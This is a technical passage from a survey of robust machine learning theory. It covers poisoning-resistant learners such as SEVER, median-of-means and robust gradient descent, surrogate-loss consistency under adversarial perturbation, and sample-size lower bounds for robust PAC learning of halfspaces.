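The line-fitting example from the previous section, with 99 points at (1, 1) and one at (100, −100), shows why SEVER scores gradients and not losses. Least squares gives a slope of −0.98. The outlier's residual is then 1.96 in size, slightly less than the 1.98 of the good points, so a rule that removes the examples with the largest loss would start with the good ones. But with loss ½(wx − y)², the outlier has a gradient of 196 and each good point has −1.98, which gives the outlier a score of about 38,000 and each good point a score of about 4. The filter always removes the outlier, after which the fit has slope 1, and has about one chance in 10,000 of removing the good points with it.

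When SEVER stops, the fitted w makes the average gradient of the remaining examples zero (or, at the edge of the allowed region, leaves no inward direction that lowers their loss). Because no direction has excess variance, this average is within order σ√η of the gradient of L_D. If L_D is convex, then

L_D(w) − L_D(w*) ≤ ∇L_D(w)·(w − w*),

so the excess risk over the ball ‖w‖ ≤ B is of order Bσ√η. The dimension does not appear.

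RLM can serve as the fitting step. The penalty λ‖w‖² makes the objective strongly convex, and it doesn't change the scores because it adds the same vector to every gradient. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the excess is of order ησ²/λ in the strongly convex case. The corresponding bound for plain RLM has ρ²η²/λ instead, where ρ limits the length of every gradient.

The proof allows the adversary to inspect and replace examples, and its conclusion holds with probability at least 9/10. The number of corrupted examples remaining plus the number of clean ones removed starts at no more than ηm and does not grow on average, so with that probability it never exceeds 10ηm. The main assumption is that there is a single set of at least (1 − η)m good examples whose gradients, at every w, have spread at most σ in every direction and an average within σ√η of the expected gradient. The set must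 be the same for every w because SEVER never restores an example it has removed.

For linear predictors, this condition holds with a sample size of order d/η, up to logarithmic factors. The loss must be 1-Lipschitz in the prediction and at most 1 when the prediction is 0, as the hinge and logistic losses are, and the inputs must have mean square at most 1 in every direction. The excess risk over ‖w‖ ≤ B is then of order (1 + B)√η. For least squares with independent noise and bounded fourth moments, Diakonikolas and colleagues state an error in w of order √η but require d⁵/η² examples, which is 10¹⁴ for 100 features and η = 1%.

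### SEVER on ridge regression and support vector machines

In the experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a few rounds. They compared it with methods that remove examples with distant inputs, large losses or large gradients, and with RANSAC, which fits many random subsamples and keeps the best fit.

The attack on ridge regression uses its closed-form solution, which is proportional to a matrix times Σyᵢxᵢ. The planted examples contribute −Σyᵢxᵢ, so the fitted w is zero and the model always predicts 0. Adjusting the size of the planted inputs and responses, and adding a little noise, produced attacks that none of the rival methods could detect. One data set was synthetic, with 500 Gaussian features and 5,000 training examples. The other recorded the activity of drug compounds, with 410 features and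 3,084 training examples.

SEVER clearly outperformed the other methods once outliers made up about 1.5% of the synthetic data or 5.5% of the drug data. With 10% outliers in the drug data, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the others and 1.23 without outliers. Most of the other methods did worse than no defence because they removed mainly good examples, which increased the outliers' share of the data. Attacks tuned against SEVER did little damage.

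The attacks on support vector machines came from an existing poisoning algorithm run with many settings. On synthetic data with 500 features, the clean test error was 5.8%. Removing the examples with the largest loss left a worst-case error above 30% with 1.5% outliers, while SEVER's error never exceeded 9.05% under any attack. On the Enron spam data, where the clean error was 3%, the worst attack using 1% outliers raised the error to 7.34% for SEVER and to 13.43–20.48% for the other methods.

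With 3% outliers, SEVER's worst error on the spam data rose to 13.53%. Six of the 48 attacks succeeded because some planted messages were far enough on the correct side of the first fitted boundary to have zero hinge loss. Their gradients were therefore also zero, so the first filter missed them. They did harm only after SEVER had removed the other planted messages and refitted. A third round of filtering brought the error below 7.4% on all six attacks.

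These experiments are easier than the theorem's setting in some ways, because the adversary only added examples, the experimenters chose the penalty using clean data, and every filter was given the approximate number of examples to remove. But the spam data have 5,116 features and only 4,137 training messages. That is far fewer messages than d/η, which is over 500,000 at η = 1%, so the theorem does not explain why SEVER worked on these data.

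### The optimal rate under bounded gradient covariance

In *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) determine the best possible excess risk for general convex problems, up to logarithmic factors. Their adversary also inspects the sample and replaces up to ηm examples. They assume that L_D is convex and smooth, that w lies in a bounded convex set, and that at every w the gradients have standard deviation at most σ in every direction. Individual gradients can be arbitrarily long, so the inputs can be unbounded, for example Gaussian. The squared loss is also allowed if the inputs and responses have bounded fourth moments, but σ must then bound the standard deviation at every allowed w, so it grows with B.

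Their learner uses projected gradient descent, which takes a step against the estimated gradient and then moves back to the nearest allowed w. It estimates gradients only at the points of a fixed grid (a "net"). At each step it

- rounds the current w to the nearest grid point w′;
- computes the gradients of all m examples at w′ and estimates their clean mean with a filter;
- takes a step from w using this estimate, and projects the result onto the allowed set.

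The algorithm outputs the average of all its iterates. The filter lowers the weights of suspicious examples instead of deleting them. It restarts at every step, so the set of good examples may differ from one w to another.

The grid is needed because the iterates depend on the corrupted sample. For one w fixed in advance, the filter's error is at most of order σ(√η + √(d/m) + √(log(1/τ)/m)) with probability 1 − τ, but the bound must hold at every point the learner might reach. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about d times a logarithmic factor, so requiring the bound at all of them at once only adds another term like √(d/m). Gao and colleagues make the grid fine enough that, by the smoothness of L_D, the gradients at w and its nearest grid point w′ differ by at most σ√η. The number of grid points is exponential in d, but the learner never lists them, because it can find the nearest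 one by rounding each coordinate.

With enough steps, the optimisation error becomes negligible, and the errors in the gradient estimates cost at most their size times the diameter of the allowed set. For the ball ‖w‖ ≤ B, the excess risk is therefore of order

B(σ√η + σ√(d/m)),

up to logarithmic factors in the second term. Once m is about d/η, the sampling term is no larger than the corruption term, and more data cannot improve the order of the bound.

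If L_D has kinks, Gao and colleagues smooth the expected loss by evaluating each example's loss at its own small random shift of w. G then replaces σ in the bound, where G² is an upper bound on the mean squared gradient in every direction. The user doesn't need to know σ either, because running the filter first gives a usable lower estimate for setting the grid.

No learner can improve on σ√η under these assumptions. Gao and colleagues argue this using two distributions that the adversary can make indistinguishable. However, every w has the same expected loss on one of them, so a learner that always returned the best w for the other would succeed on both. The proof can be repaired by using two distributions that are mirror images of each other. Let the loss be −wx, where w is a single weight between −B and B. In the first distribution, x equals σ√(2/η) with probability η/2 and 0 otherwise.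 In the second, x equals −σ√(2/η) with probability η/2 and 0 otherwise. The gradient has standard deviation at most σ in both cases, and the mean of x is σ√(η/2) in the first and −σ√(η/2) in the second.

With probability close to 1, fewer than ηm examples in a large sample are nonzero, so the adversary can replace them all with zeros. The learner then sees only zeros and cannot tell which case it is in. Whatever w it returns, its excess risk is σ√(η/2)(B − w) in one case and σ√(η/2)(B + w) in the other, and the larger of these is at least Bσ√(η/2), however large the sample. The other term, σ√(d/m), is necessary even without an adversary. If each of d coordinates has a mean of about ±σ/√m, a sample of size m leaves many of the signs uncertain.

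### The correction to SEVER's sample size

For general smooth losses, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave a sample size of order dL²/(ησ²), up to logarithms, where L is the greatest distance of any clean gradient from the mean. Gao and colleagues found fault with the concentration inequality in the proof and replaced the result with

dL²/(ησ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴.

When d = 10,000, η = 1% and L = σ√d, the original formula gives 10¹⁰ examples and the corrected one about 10¹², while the grid-based learner needs 10⁶ (all up to constants and logarithmic factors).

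The added term may be avoidable. It comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to squared projections of the gradients, and that inequality uses only their range, 0 to L². The multiplicative Chernoff bound also uses the fact that the squares average at most σ². It gives the failure probability stated in the original proof, exp(−c·mσ²/L²) for some constant c, so the first term is sufficient. A sample size of order d/η is a large improvement for general convex losses, but SEVER already had one of that order for linear predictors with Lipschitz losses.

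### Comparison with bounded-loss RLM

As the previous section showed, corruption adds loss of order ρBη for RLM with linear predictors and gradients of norm at most ρ. For the robust learners, it adds loss of order σB√η. For a given η, which of the two is smaller depends on how ρ compares with σ.

This example uses the hinge loss with d = 10,000 independent features of variance 1. Inputs have length about 100, so ρ is about 100, while σ is about 1. The table gives the corruption terms per unit of B, ignoring all constants and logarithms.

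| Corrupted fraction η | RLM, ρη | Robust gradients, σ√η | d/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 10 million |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 million |
| 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.003 | 1 billion |

At 1% corruption, robust gradient estimation reduces the term tenfold. The two bounds are equal at η = 1/d, and RLM has the better bound when η is smaller. This is consistent with the lower bound because the hard example used to prove it has gradients of length σ√(2/η). When η is below 1/d, that length exceeds ρ, so the example violates the condition that RLM relies on.

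A learner can achieve the smaller of the two terms without knowing which it is. If it first discards inputs with norm above ρ, every remaining gradient has norm at most ρ. The examples SEVER keeps differ from the clean sample in at most a constant multiple of ηm places, so the error in the average gradient is at most of order min(ρη, σ√η).

The sampling terms also match in this example, since RLM's ρB/√m equals σB√(d/m) when ρ = σ√d. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, ρ may be far below σ√d, and RLM's bound for clean data is then smaller. For general convex problems, RLM's corruption term is of order ρB√η, so robust gradients have the smaller corruption term whenever σ is below ρ.

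### Medians of block averages

A different approach avoids searching for outliers. To estimate the mean of m numbers, split them at random into k equal blocks, average each block, and take the median of the k averages. An adversary who changes ηm numbers can spoil at most ηm blocks, so with k above 2ηm most blocks remain clean. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, prove that with a suitable k the error is at most of order

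σ(√(log(2/δ)/m) + √η)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for any distribution with standard deviation σ and any η up to 0.4.

The √η comes from the block size. With k = 2.5ηm, each block holds 1/(2.5η) numbers, which is 40 when η = 1%. The averages of clean blocks then have a standard deviation of σ/√40, or about 0.16σ, and the adversary can move the median within that spread. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the spread, because it adds more blocks without making them larger.

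If only the variance is known, no estimator has an error of better order than √η. For subgaussian distributions, de Juan and Mazuelas show that the median of means has an error of order η^(2/3), while the trimmed mean, which removes the extreme values before averaging, has an error of order η√(log(1/η)). At η = 1%, these three rates are 0.1, 0.046 and 0.021. The median of means achieves an error of order η when the distribution is Gaussian or belongs to a class of symmetric distributions that includes some with heavy tails.

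Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle built a learner on this estimator, called min-max median-of-means, which compares each candidate w with every alternative v. For each pair, it averages the difference ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(v, z) over each block and takes the median of these averages, M(w, v). It returns the w that minimises the maximum of M(w, v) over v. A penalty on w, minus the same penalty on v, can be added to M.

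Suppose the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction and the inputs have mean square at most σ² in every direction. The difference in loss on one example then has standard deviation at most σ‖w − v‖, which is at most 2σB. For a fixed pair, M(w, v) is therefore within order Bσ√η of the true difference L_D(w) − L_D(v). If this holds for all pairs at once, which adds a further term that shrinks with m, then M(w*, v) is at most of order Bσ√η for the best w* and every challenger v. For the selected w, M(w, w*) is also at most of this order. The corruption term therefore matches that of the gradient filters, and the learner does not need to estimate a covariance.

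The disadvantage is computational. A median of convex functions need not be convex, so the min-max problem may have poor local solutions. A practical heuristic finds the block whose average is the median, takes gradient steps for w and v on that block, then draws new blocks, but it is not guaranteed to reach the min-max solution.

### Corrupted training data and a shifted test distribution

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, combine the two kinds of tampering. An adversary replaces a fraction η of the training sample, and the test distribution may differ from the clean one by up to r in Wasserstein distance. The goal is to minimise the worst-case expected loss over these shifts.

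Earlier methods often treated the outliers as part of the shift and looked for a w that works on every distribution near the contaminated sample. Li and colleagues object that this confuses outliers in training with outliers at test time, and that some of the resulting guarantees get worse as the dimension grows. They treat the two problems separately. For a linear predictor with a convex Lipschitz loss, the worst shift adds only a penalty on the weights, which an adversary cannot corrupt because it doesn't depend on the data. When only the inputs can shift, the penalty is r‖w‖* times the Lipschitz constant, as with the pooled adversary of Xu and colleagues.

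The remaining task is to minimise an average loss on corrupted examples. A convex loss is the maximum of its tangent lines, so each example's loss can be written as a maximum over slopes βᵢ. With the slopes fixed, the inputs affect the choice of w only through the average of βᵢxᵢ, which a filter can estimate. The algorithm alternates between updating w with this robust average and updating the slopes with the raw examples. For a 1-Lipschitz loss and about d/η examples, its error in the worst-case loss is of order ‖w*‖σ√η, where σ now bounds the spread of the inputs. The method needs no limit on ‖w‖ in advance. It excludes the squared loss, because moving a tiny amount of probability very far can make the expected squared loss infinite.

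A similar result follows for an adversary who may move every test input by up to r, as in the earlier sections. Under Euclidean perturbations, the robust hinge loss has gradient −yx + r w/‖w‖ wherever it is positive. If the inputs have mean square at most σ² in every direction, the root-mean-square gradient in any direction is at most σ + r. The version of the theorem by Gao and colleagues for losses with kinks then bounds the excess robust loss by order

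B(σ + r)(√η + √(d/m)).

With σ = 1 and r = 0.1, defending against both adversaries raises the corruption term by a tenth. For maximum-norm perturbations, r√d replaces r in the same calculation, which may make the result pessimistic.

### Corrupted responses with clean inputs

For regression with clean Gaussian inputs, the previous section gave Chinot's error of order √(d/m) + η and his claim that no method can improve on it. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, show that this claim is wrong for one natural model. Each response is corrupted independently with probability η, and the corrupted value may depend on the input. With noise of standard deviation s, the best achievable error in w is of order

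s(√(d/m) + η/√(log(mη²/d + e))),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. The error therefore goes to zero as m/d grows, even if η stays at 10%.

With one feature, the method keeps only examples with |x| ≥ t and minimises the sum of their absolute residuals. An error in the slope changes the prediction at x in proportion to |x|, so a corrupted response at a large input can shift the fitted slope less. Keeping only these examples divides the effect of corruption by t, but a larger t leaves fewer of them. With η = 10% and a million examples, the logarithm is about 9.2, so the corruption term falls to about a third of its former size. The method does the opposite of the usual advice to discard extreme inputs, and it works only because the adversary cannot set the inputs.

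Diakonikolas and colleagues show that an error of order s(√(d/m) + η) is again unavoidable if the adversary can choose which responses to corrupt after seeing the data. Chinot's rate is therefore optimal against this stronger adversary.

In high dimension, keeping the longest inputs does not help, because almost all Gaussian inputs have length close to √d. The optimal method looks for large projections in every direction, which takes too long to compute. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no fast method exists. They consider statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of functions chosen by the algorithm. Any such algorithm that beats the order sη needs either exponentially many queries or one query of exponentially fine accuracy. They also prove a corresponding barrier for methods based on low-degree polynomials. These results cover a broad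 range of known techniques but do not rule out every polynomial-time algorithm. If the barrier does hold for all of them, convex methods such as Huber regression already have the best practical rate for corrupted responses.

### Counting mistakes instead of surrogate loss

For the 0-1 loss, one can ask exactly what multiple of η a learner's error rate must reach. Suppose some rule c* in a known class labels every clean example correctly, and an adversary replaces ηm of the m training examples. A learner that minimises training mistakes has an error rate of up to 2η, plus a term ε that vanishes with more data. The rule c* makes at most ηm mistakes on the corrupted sample, so the learner's rule makes at most ηm as well. The learner's mistakes could all fall on clean examples, and its rule could also be wrong on the ηm examples that the adversary removed, for a total of 2ηm mistakes on the original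 sample.

In some problems, no deterministic classifier can guarantee error below 2η. Suppose one input has probability 2η and the class contains two rules that disagree only on that input. The adversary relabels half of the input's copies in the training set, so the learner sees both labels equally often and cannot tell which rule is correct. Either fixed prediction may be wrong with probability 2η, but predicting that input's label by a coin toss gives error η under either rule.

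A 2026 algorithm by Blanc uses such randomised predictions to reach η + ε in general, but it takes too long to run. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (September 2026), Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues make the approach efficient when the learner can call a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest training mistakes. Besides the corrupted sample, the learner needs clean unlabelled inputs from the test distribution.

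Both methods give every candidate rule c an allowance, which estimates how much corruption the adversary would have needed to produce the observed sample if c were the true rule. The goal is a classifier whose disagreement with each c is at most c's allowance plus ε. The true rule's allowance is at most about η, so the classifier's error is at most about η + ε.

Klivans and colleagues find this classifier by online convex optimisation, which covers methods that make a sequence of choices and do nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight. In each round, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over rules and forms their weighted majority vote. It then shifts probability towards rules whose disagreement with the vote exceeds their allowance. Blanc's analysis shows that this excess, averaged over the current distribution, is at most ε. The online guarantee extends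 the bound to every fixed rule, including the unknown c*, on average over the rounds. Drawing one of the majority votes at random gives error η + ε.

The required sample size is of order V log(1/ε)/ε⁴ for a class of VC dimension V, ignoring the confidence term. The mistake-minimising subroutine is NP-hard for linear classifiers, so Klivans and colleagues also give an algorithm for well-behaved input distributions that approximates the classifier by polynomials. For a single linear classifier with Gaussian inputs, its running time is d raised to a power of about 1/ε². This is polynomial in d for fixed ε, but the exponent is about 100 at ε = 0.1.

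## Impossibility results for both kinds of perturbation

The guarantees so far for perturbed test inputs bound a convex learner's robust loss. A user of a classifier is more likely to care about its robust error, or corrupted-input risk, which is the share of inputs that an adversary can push to a wrong prediction. The robust hinge loss is an upper bound on the robust error, but a learner can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible robust hinge loss while its robust error stays far above the minimum.

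### Low robust loss with many robust mistakes

Part of this gap does not come from the adversary. Take one feature and predictors wx, let 90% of inputs satisfy x = y and the other 10% satisfy x = −20y, and let r = 0.5. Any w > 0 has a robust error of 10%. But the outliers dominate the average loss, and w = −0.051 minimises the robust hinge loss, with a robust error of 90%. The robust logistic loss also has its minimum at a negative w. Both minimisers are still negative at r = 0, where there is no perturbation, because no linear predictor fits both groups of points.

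This problem disappears on clean data if the learner may use any function of x. The hinge, logistic and squared losses are then consistent, which means that for every distribution and any sequence of predictors, if the expected surrogate loss approaches its minimum, so does the error rate.

The hinge loss can be inconsistent under adversarial perturbation. Let x be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let the label be a fair coin toss independent of x, and let r = 2, so that the adversary can move either input onto the other. No classifier has robust error below ½, and a constant prediction achieves ½. For w > 0, the predictor wx has an average robust hinge loss of 1 + 2w, which tends to the lowest possible value, 1, as w → 0. But its robust error is 1 for every w > 0, because the adversary can reach an input where wx has the wrong sign.

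Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that no convex loss of the margin is consistent under test-time perturbation. If ℓ(t) is the loss at margin t and both labels are equally likely, a score of t has average loss ½ℓ(t) + ½ℓ(−t), which is at least ℓ(0) when ℓ is convex. Scores near zero therefore have about the lowest average loss possible, and their signs are the easiest for an adversary to change.

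Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion for linear predictors in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. They fix ‖w‖ = 1 and consider Euclidean perturbations, so a prediction is robustly correct only if y w·x > r. They study calibration, a pointwise version of consistency. A loss is calibrated if, at each input and for each label probability, a nearly minimal expected surrogate loss implies a nearly minimal expected robust error. A calibrated loss must therefore penalise scores between −r and r more than the best scores outside that band. No convex loss does this when both labels are equally likely, including the robust hinge loss, which for ‖w‖ = 1 is the ordinary hinge loss shifted by r.

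The published version of that paper also claimed that calibration implies consistency. Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrigendum after Awasthi and others found a counterexample. The negative result still holds, because a distribution concentrated on a single input turns a failure of calibration into a failure of consistency, but their positive results for non-convex losses now hold only pointwise. Meunier and colleagues objected separately to counting a score of exactly 0 as a mistake for both labels, a convention under which convex losses fail even without an adversary. They count 0 as a positive prediction instead and still find that every convex loss fails.

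### Which losses pass, and when convex ones do

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. A continuous, non-increasing loss that tends to 0 for large margins is consistent under perturbation if and only if some t satisfies

½ℓ(t) + ½ℓ(−t) < ℓ(0).

The ramp loss, the hinge loss capped at 1, passes because at t = 1 the left side is ½ and ℓ(0) is 1. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + eᵗ) fails because its values at t and −t always average to ½, but it passes after any shift to the right. Bao and colleagues use "ramp" for a loss that falls from 1 at margin −1 to 0 at margin 1. That version is symmetric like the sigmoid and also needs a shift to pass.

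For the capped hinge loss, also called the ramp loss, the excess robust error is at most the excess robust loss. A classifier with outputs ±1 has a ramp loss equal to its 0-1 loss, so the lowest robust ramp loss is no higher than the lowest robust error. Since the ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss, the two minima are equal, and any predictor's robust error exceeds this minimum by no more than its robust ramp loss does. Frank and Niles-Weed left similar bounds for other losses open, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) studies this question of convergence rates.

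Convex losses can be calibrated or consistent under perturbation when labels are clear enough. Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier has zero robust error, every loss that is calibrated on clean data is also consistent under perturbation. Bao and colleagues assume instead that the likelier label at each input has probability at least (1 + ξ)/2. For linear predictors, the hinge loss is then calibrated for every ξ > 0, but the logistic loss is calibrated only if ξ > tanh(r/2). At r = 0.1, the likelier label must have probability above 52.5%. The logistic loss has this threshold because its best score for label probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), must be more than r from zero.

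Bao and colleagues ran simulations with two Gaussian classes in the plane, 500 training points and r = 0.1. Linear predictors trained with shifted ramp and sigmoid losses approached the lowest robust error, but those trained with the logistic loss did not. The hinge loss came close on the original data but failed after they flipped the labels of positive points near the boundary. On the flipped data, the best classifier under the hinge loss left 10.4% of points within the adversary's reach, compared with 1.2% under the ramp loss.

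The results on MNIST were less uniform. For distinguishing 0 from 1, the robust error was 3.4% with the ramp loss, 8.7% with the hinge loss and 32.1% with the logistic loss, but for 0 and 5 the ramp and hinge losses tied at 23.3%. All these experiments rescaled the parameters to length 1 after every step. Ordinary logistic regression can sharpen its predictions by lengthening w, so the logistic figures don't reliably indicate how it would perform with only a mild penalty on that length.

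### What a better threshold repairs

In the coin-toss example, every score that the adversary can reach with the predictor wx lies between −3w and 3w. If the classifier predicts + whenever the score exceeds −4w, its prediction is constant and its robust error is ½, the optimum. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, show that this repair works in general, and they dispute the advice to abandon convex losses. For the logistic loss they prove that, with the best threshold,

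excess robust error ≤ 1.23 × √(excess robust logistic loss).

An excess loss of 0.01 thus limits the excess error to about 12 percentage points, and one of 0.0001 limits it to about 1.2 points.

Their proof is based on writing the robust loss of a score function g as an integral over all thresholds t. The integrand is a weighted count of the robust mistakes that g makes with threshold t, with weight −ℓ′(t) on positive examples and −ℓ′(−t) on negative ones. If the integral is close to its minimum, the weighted count must be close to its own minimum for most t. For t near 0 the two weights are almost equal, so the count is almost the ordinary robust error. But a single threshold contributes nothing to the integral, so the robust error of g at exactly t = 0 can still be far above the minimum.

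Li and Telgarsky let the user choose the threshold t to minimise the robust error, while Meunier and colleagues and Frank and Niles-Weed keep it at 0, which explains their apparent disagreement. For a linear predictor, t is easy to choose on held-out data, because the prediction on an example is robustly correct exactly when y(w·x − t) > r‖w‖*, and t is the only number to search for.

But both sides measure excess against all measurable functions, which is a demanding benchmark for a linear learner. In the outlier example, w = −0.051 has a robust error of 90%, which the best threshold only lowers to 45%, while a positive w has 10%. The theorem still holds there because a non-linear function can fit every point and bring the robust loss to zero, so the linear predictor's excess loss is large. Li and Telgarsky apply their result to shallow neural networks, proving that adversarial training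 with early stopping approaches the optimal robust loss if the adversary always finds the worst perturbation. They also show that continuous functions can approach the same optimum as measurable ones, so a Gaussian-kernel learner could approach it in principle, although finding the worst perturbation is no longer a convex problem.

### Exponential sample sizes under error-region risk

Under error-region risk, the adversary succeeds only by reaching a point where the prediction differs from that point's own true label. The number of examples needed can then be very large, even for halfspaces. In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) study d-dimensional inputs scaled to have length about d. The adversary may move each input by up to κd, where κ tends to 0 as d grows. They prove that a learner needs 2^Ω(κ²d) examples, where Ω(κ²d) means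 at least a constant times κ²d.

Two conditions are enough for the proof. The first is that the inputs are concentrated, so that small perturbations of the points in any set that isn't too improbable cover almost the whole space. The second is that, for any small probability down to about 2^(−d), the class contains a pair of functions that disagree with that probability. Halfspaces with Gaussian inputs satisfy both. In the usual scaling, these inputs have length about √d, and the budget becomes r = κ√d.

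1. Choose two halfspaces through the origin that disagree on a region of probability 1/(100m).
2. With probability at least 99%, none of the m training examples falls in this region, so the learner returns the same classifier h whichever halfspace is the true one. For at least one of them, h is wrong on half of the region or more, and so has a clean error of at least 1/(200m).
3. Among all sets of a given Gaussian probability, a halfspace grows least when every point within distance r is added. It follows that once r ≥ √(2 ln(100m)) + 2.33, at least 99% of inputs lie within r of a point that h gets wrong.

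To keep the error-region risk below 99% with reasonable confidence, a learner therefore needs m ≥ exp((r − 2.33)²/2)/100. When d = 10,000 and r = 10 (a tenth of the typical input length), the bound is about 60 billion examples. On clean data, on the order of d/α examples are enough for error α, up to logarithmic factors.

Diochnos and colleagues show that allowing random predictions lowers the unavoidable risk only to about ½, and that the bound applies to at least half of all halfspaces. It also covers conjunctions of binary features when the adversary can flip some of the bits. Adding another variable to a conjunction of k − 1 variables changes its value on only a 2^(−k) fraction of uniformly random inputs.

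The result is even stronger for halfspaces. The region where two halfspaces through the origin disagree is a double wedge, and its edge passes through the origin of the plane spanned by the two weight vectors. A Gaussian input lies within r of that edge with probability 1 − exp(−r²/2), which is 99.2% at r = 3.1. A learner that returns a halfspace through the origin therefore has an error-region risk above 99% at this radius unless it finds the direction of the true w exactly. No finite sample is enough to do that for arbitrary real weights. Diochnos and colleagues similarly note that their lower bound becomes an impossibility result with real-valued weights. If weights are stored to finite precision, there are only finitely many candidates, and a learner can tell them apart with a large enough sample.

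These results are consistent with the polynomial sample sizes for corrupted-input risk. In the same Gaussian problem with r = 3.1, the true halfspace has error-region risk 0 but corrupted-input risk 99.8%, because almost every input lies close enough to the boundary for the adversary to move it across. No halfspace does noticeably better than a constant prediction, which has corrupted-input risk 50%. The polynomial bounds limit only the excess over that benchmark.

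The perturbation in this example is small compared with the length of a typical input but large compared with a typical input's distance from the boundary. At d = 10,000, a typical input has length 100, but half of all inputs lie within 0.67 of the boundary. If the data leave a gap of more than r on each side of the boundary, the two risks are equal and the lower bound does not apply. Diochnos and colleagues prove their bounds only for distributions with known concentration and leave images and speech as an open problem.

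### Deleting examples before the test-time attack

With a small amount of poisoning, even exponentially many examples are not enough. Suppose an adversary can delete a fraction η of the training set and later perturb the test inputs. It chooses two target functions that disagree on a region of small probability and deletes every training example in that region. The remaining examples don't distinguish the two targets, whatever the sample size, so for one of them the learner is wrong on at least half of the region. The test-time perturbations then enlarge this error as before.

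The published proof uses a region of probability up to η and shows only that the expected number of deletions is within the budget. Using a region of probability η/100 fixes this, because the adversary then makes at most ηm deletions with probability at least 99% for every m. With Gaussian inputs, d = 10,000 and η = d^(−10), a test-time budget of about 16 raises the error-region risk to 99%. The 2019 statement of the theorem omits a logarithmic factor needed to calculate this budget, but Diochnos and colleagues restore it in the later version. Against a learner that returns a halfspace through the origin, the wedge argument gives r = 3.1 for any positive η.

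Every remaining example is genuine and correctly labelled, so filters designed for poisoned data have no bad examples to remove. The two attacks together also do far more damage than the sum of what each does alone. On its own, deleting a fraction η of the examples can hide only a region of probability about η, which has little effect on clean test data. Without deletions, a finite-precision learner could in principle overcome the test-time adversary by collecting more data.

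Poisoning does much less damage under the robust hinge loss. The previous section's bound for robust stochastic convex optimisation shows that a small r only slightly increases the excess robust loss that poisoning can cause. However, that bound compares the learner with the best robust loss for the original labels, which may itself be high, while the impossibility result compares the learner with a true rule whose risk is zero.

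### Error floors from corrupted training data alone

Older results show how much error an adversary can cause on clean test inputs by corrupting the training data. In Valiant's 1985 malicious noise model, each training example has probability η of being replaced with one of the adversary's choice. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that, for any class containing two sufficiently different functions, no learner can then guarantee an error rate below η/(1 − η).

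To see why, suppose two target functions disagree on a single input of probability p = η/(1 − η). Genuine copies of this input arrive at rate (1 − η)p = η. The adversary uses its share of the sample to supply the same input with the opposite label, also at rate η. Both labels then appear equally often under either target, so any fixed prediction has error p for one of them. At η = 10%, this lower bound on the error is 11.1%.

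Nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, lets the adversary choose which examples to replace. The previous section derived a lower bound of 2η on the error of deterministic classifiers under this noise. The 2026 algorithms described there achieve a lower error only by randomising their predictions.

These lower bounds apply to regularised loss minimisation (RLM) as to any other method, but only if the distribution allows the construction behind them. Talwar's error guarantee for hinge-loss minimisation can be lower because it requires the data to be dense in every direction around nearly all clean points. An isolated input that carries only a fraction 2η of the data violates that condition. The classical adversaries also plant wrong labels and need η to be comparable to the error they aim to cause. The adversary of Diochnos and colleagues plants no wrong labels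 and can work with a smaller η, but it relies on a second attack at test time.

### When a robust learner has to leave its class

A small VC dimension guarantees that a learner can do well on clean data by choosing the function with the fewest training mistakes. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this fails under test-time perturbation, because some classes of VC dimension 1 have no robust proper learner. They also proved that every class of finite VC dimension has a robust learner if the learner may output a function outside the class, although the sample size in their result can be exponential in the VC dimension.

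A small construction that shows the obstacle uses 2k inputs, all labelled +, whose sets of allowed perturbations do not overlap. For each set T of k of these inputs, the class contains one function h_T, which predicts − at one point near each input outside T and + everywhere else. No two functions predict − at the same point, so the class cannot label two points in all four ways and has VC dimension at most 1.

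Now let the data be uniform on an unknown set T. The function h_T has zero robust error, but a proper learner must choose a set, and k/2 training examples reveal at most half of T. If the learner guesses the rest, it misses about a third of T on average, and the adversary can exploit every miss. Minimising robust training error does not help, since every set that contains the observed inputs has zero robust training error. The constant prediction + has zero robust error and needs no data, but it is not in the class. Combining such classes for every k gives a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly at any sample size.

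This does not affect linear predictors with a norm bound, since RLM is a proper learner for them with a polynomial sample size under the robust hinge loss.

### The computational cost of few robust mistakes

For halfspaces, the remaining obstacle is computation, since minimising training mistakes is NP-hard even without an adversary. Comparing the learner with the best robust error might make the task easier, because this error is at least as large as the best clean error. Suppose inputs have length at most 1 and perturbations are Euclidean with radius r. The aim is to find a halfspace whose clean error is at most a constant multiple of the best robust error, plus α.

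Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi proved in 2019 that about 1/(α²r²) examples are enough for robust proper learning, but that any proper learner needs time exponential in nearly 1/r². Their lower bound assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem 3-SAT in substantially less than exponential time. They also gave an algorithm with almost matching running time. At r = 0.1, the exponent 1/r² is 100. In 2020 they showed that maximum-norm perturbations make robust proper learning even harder.

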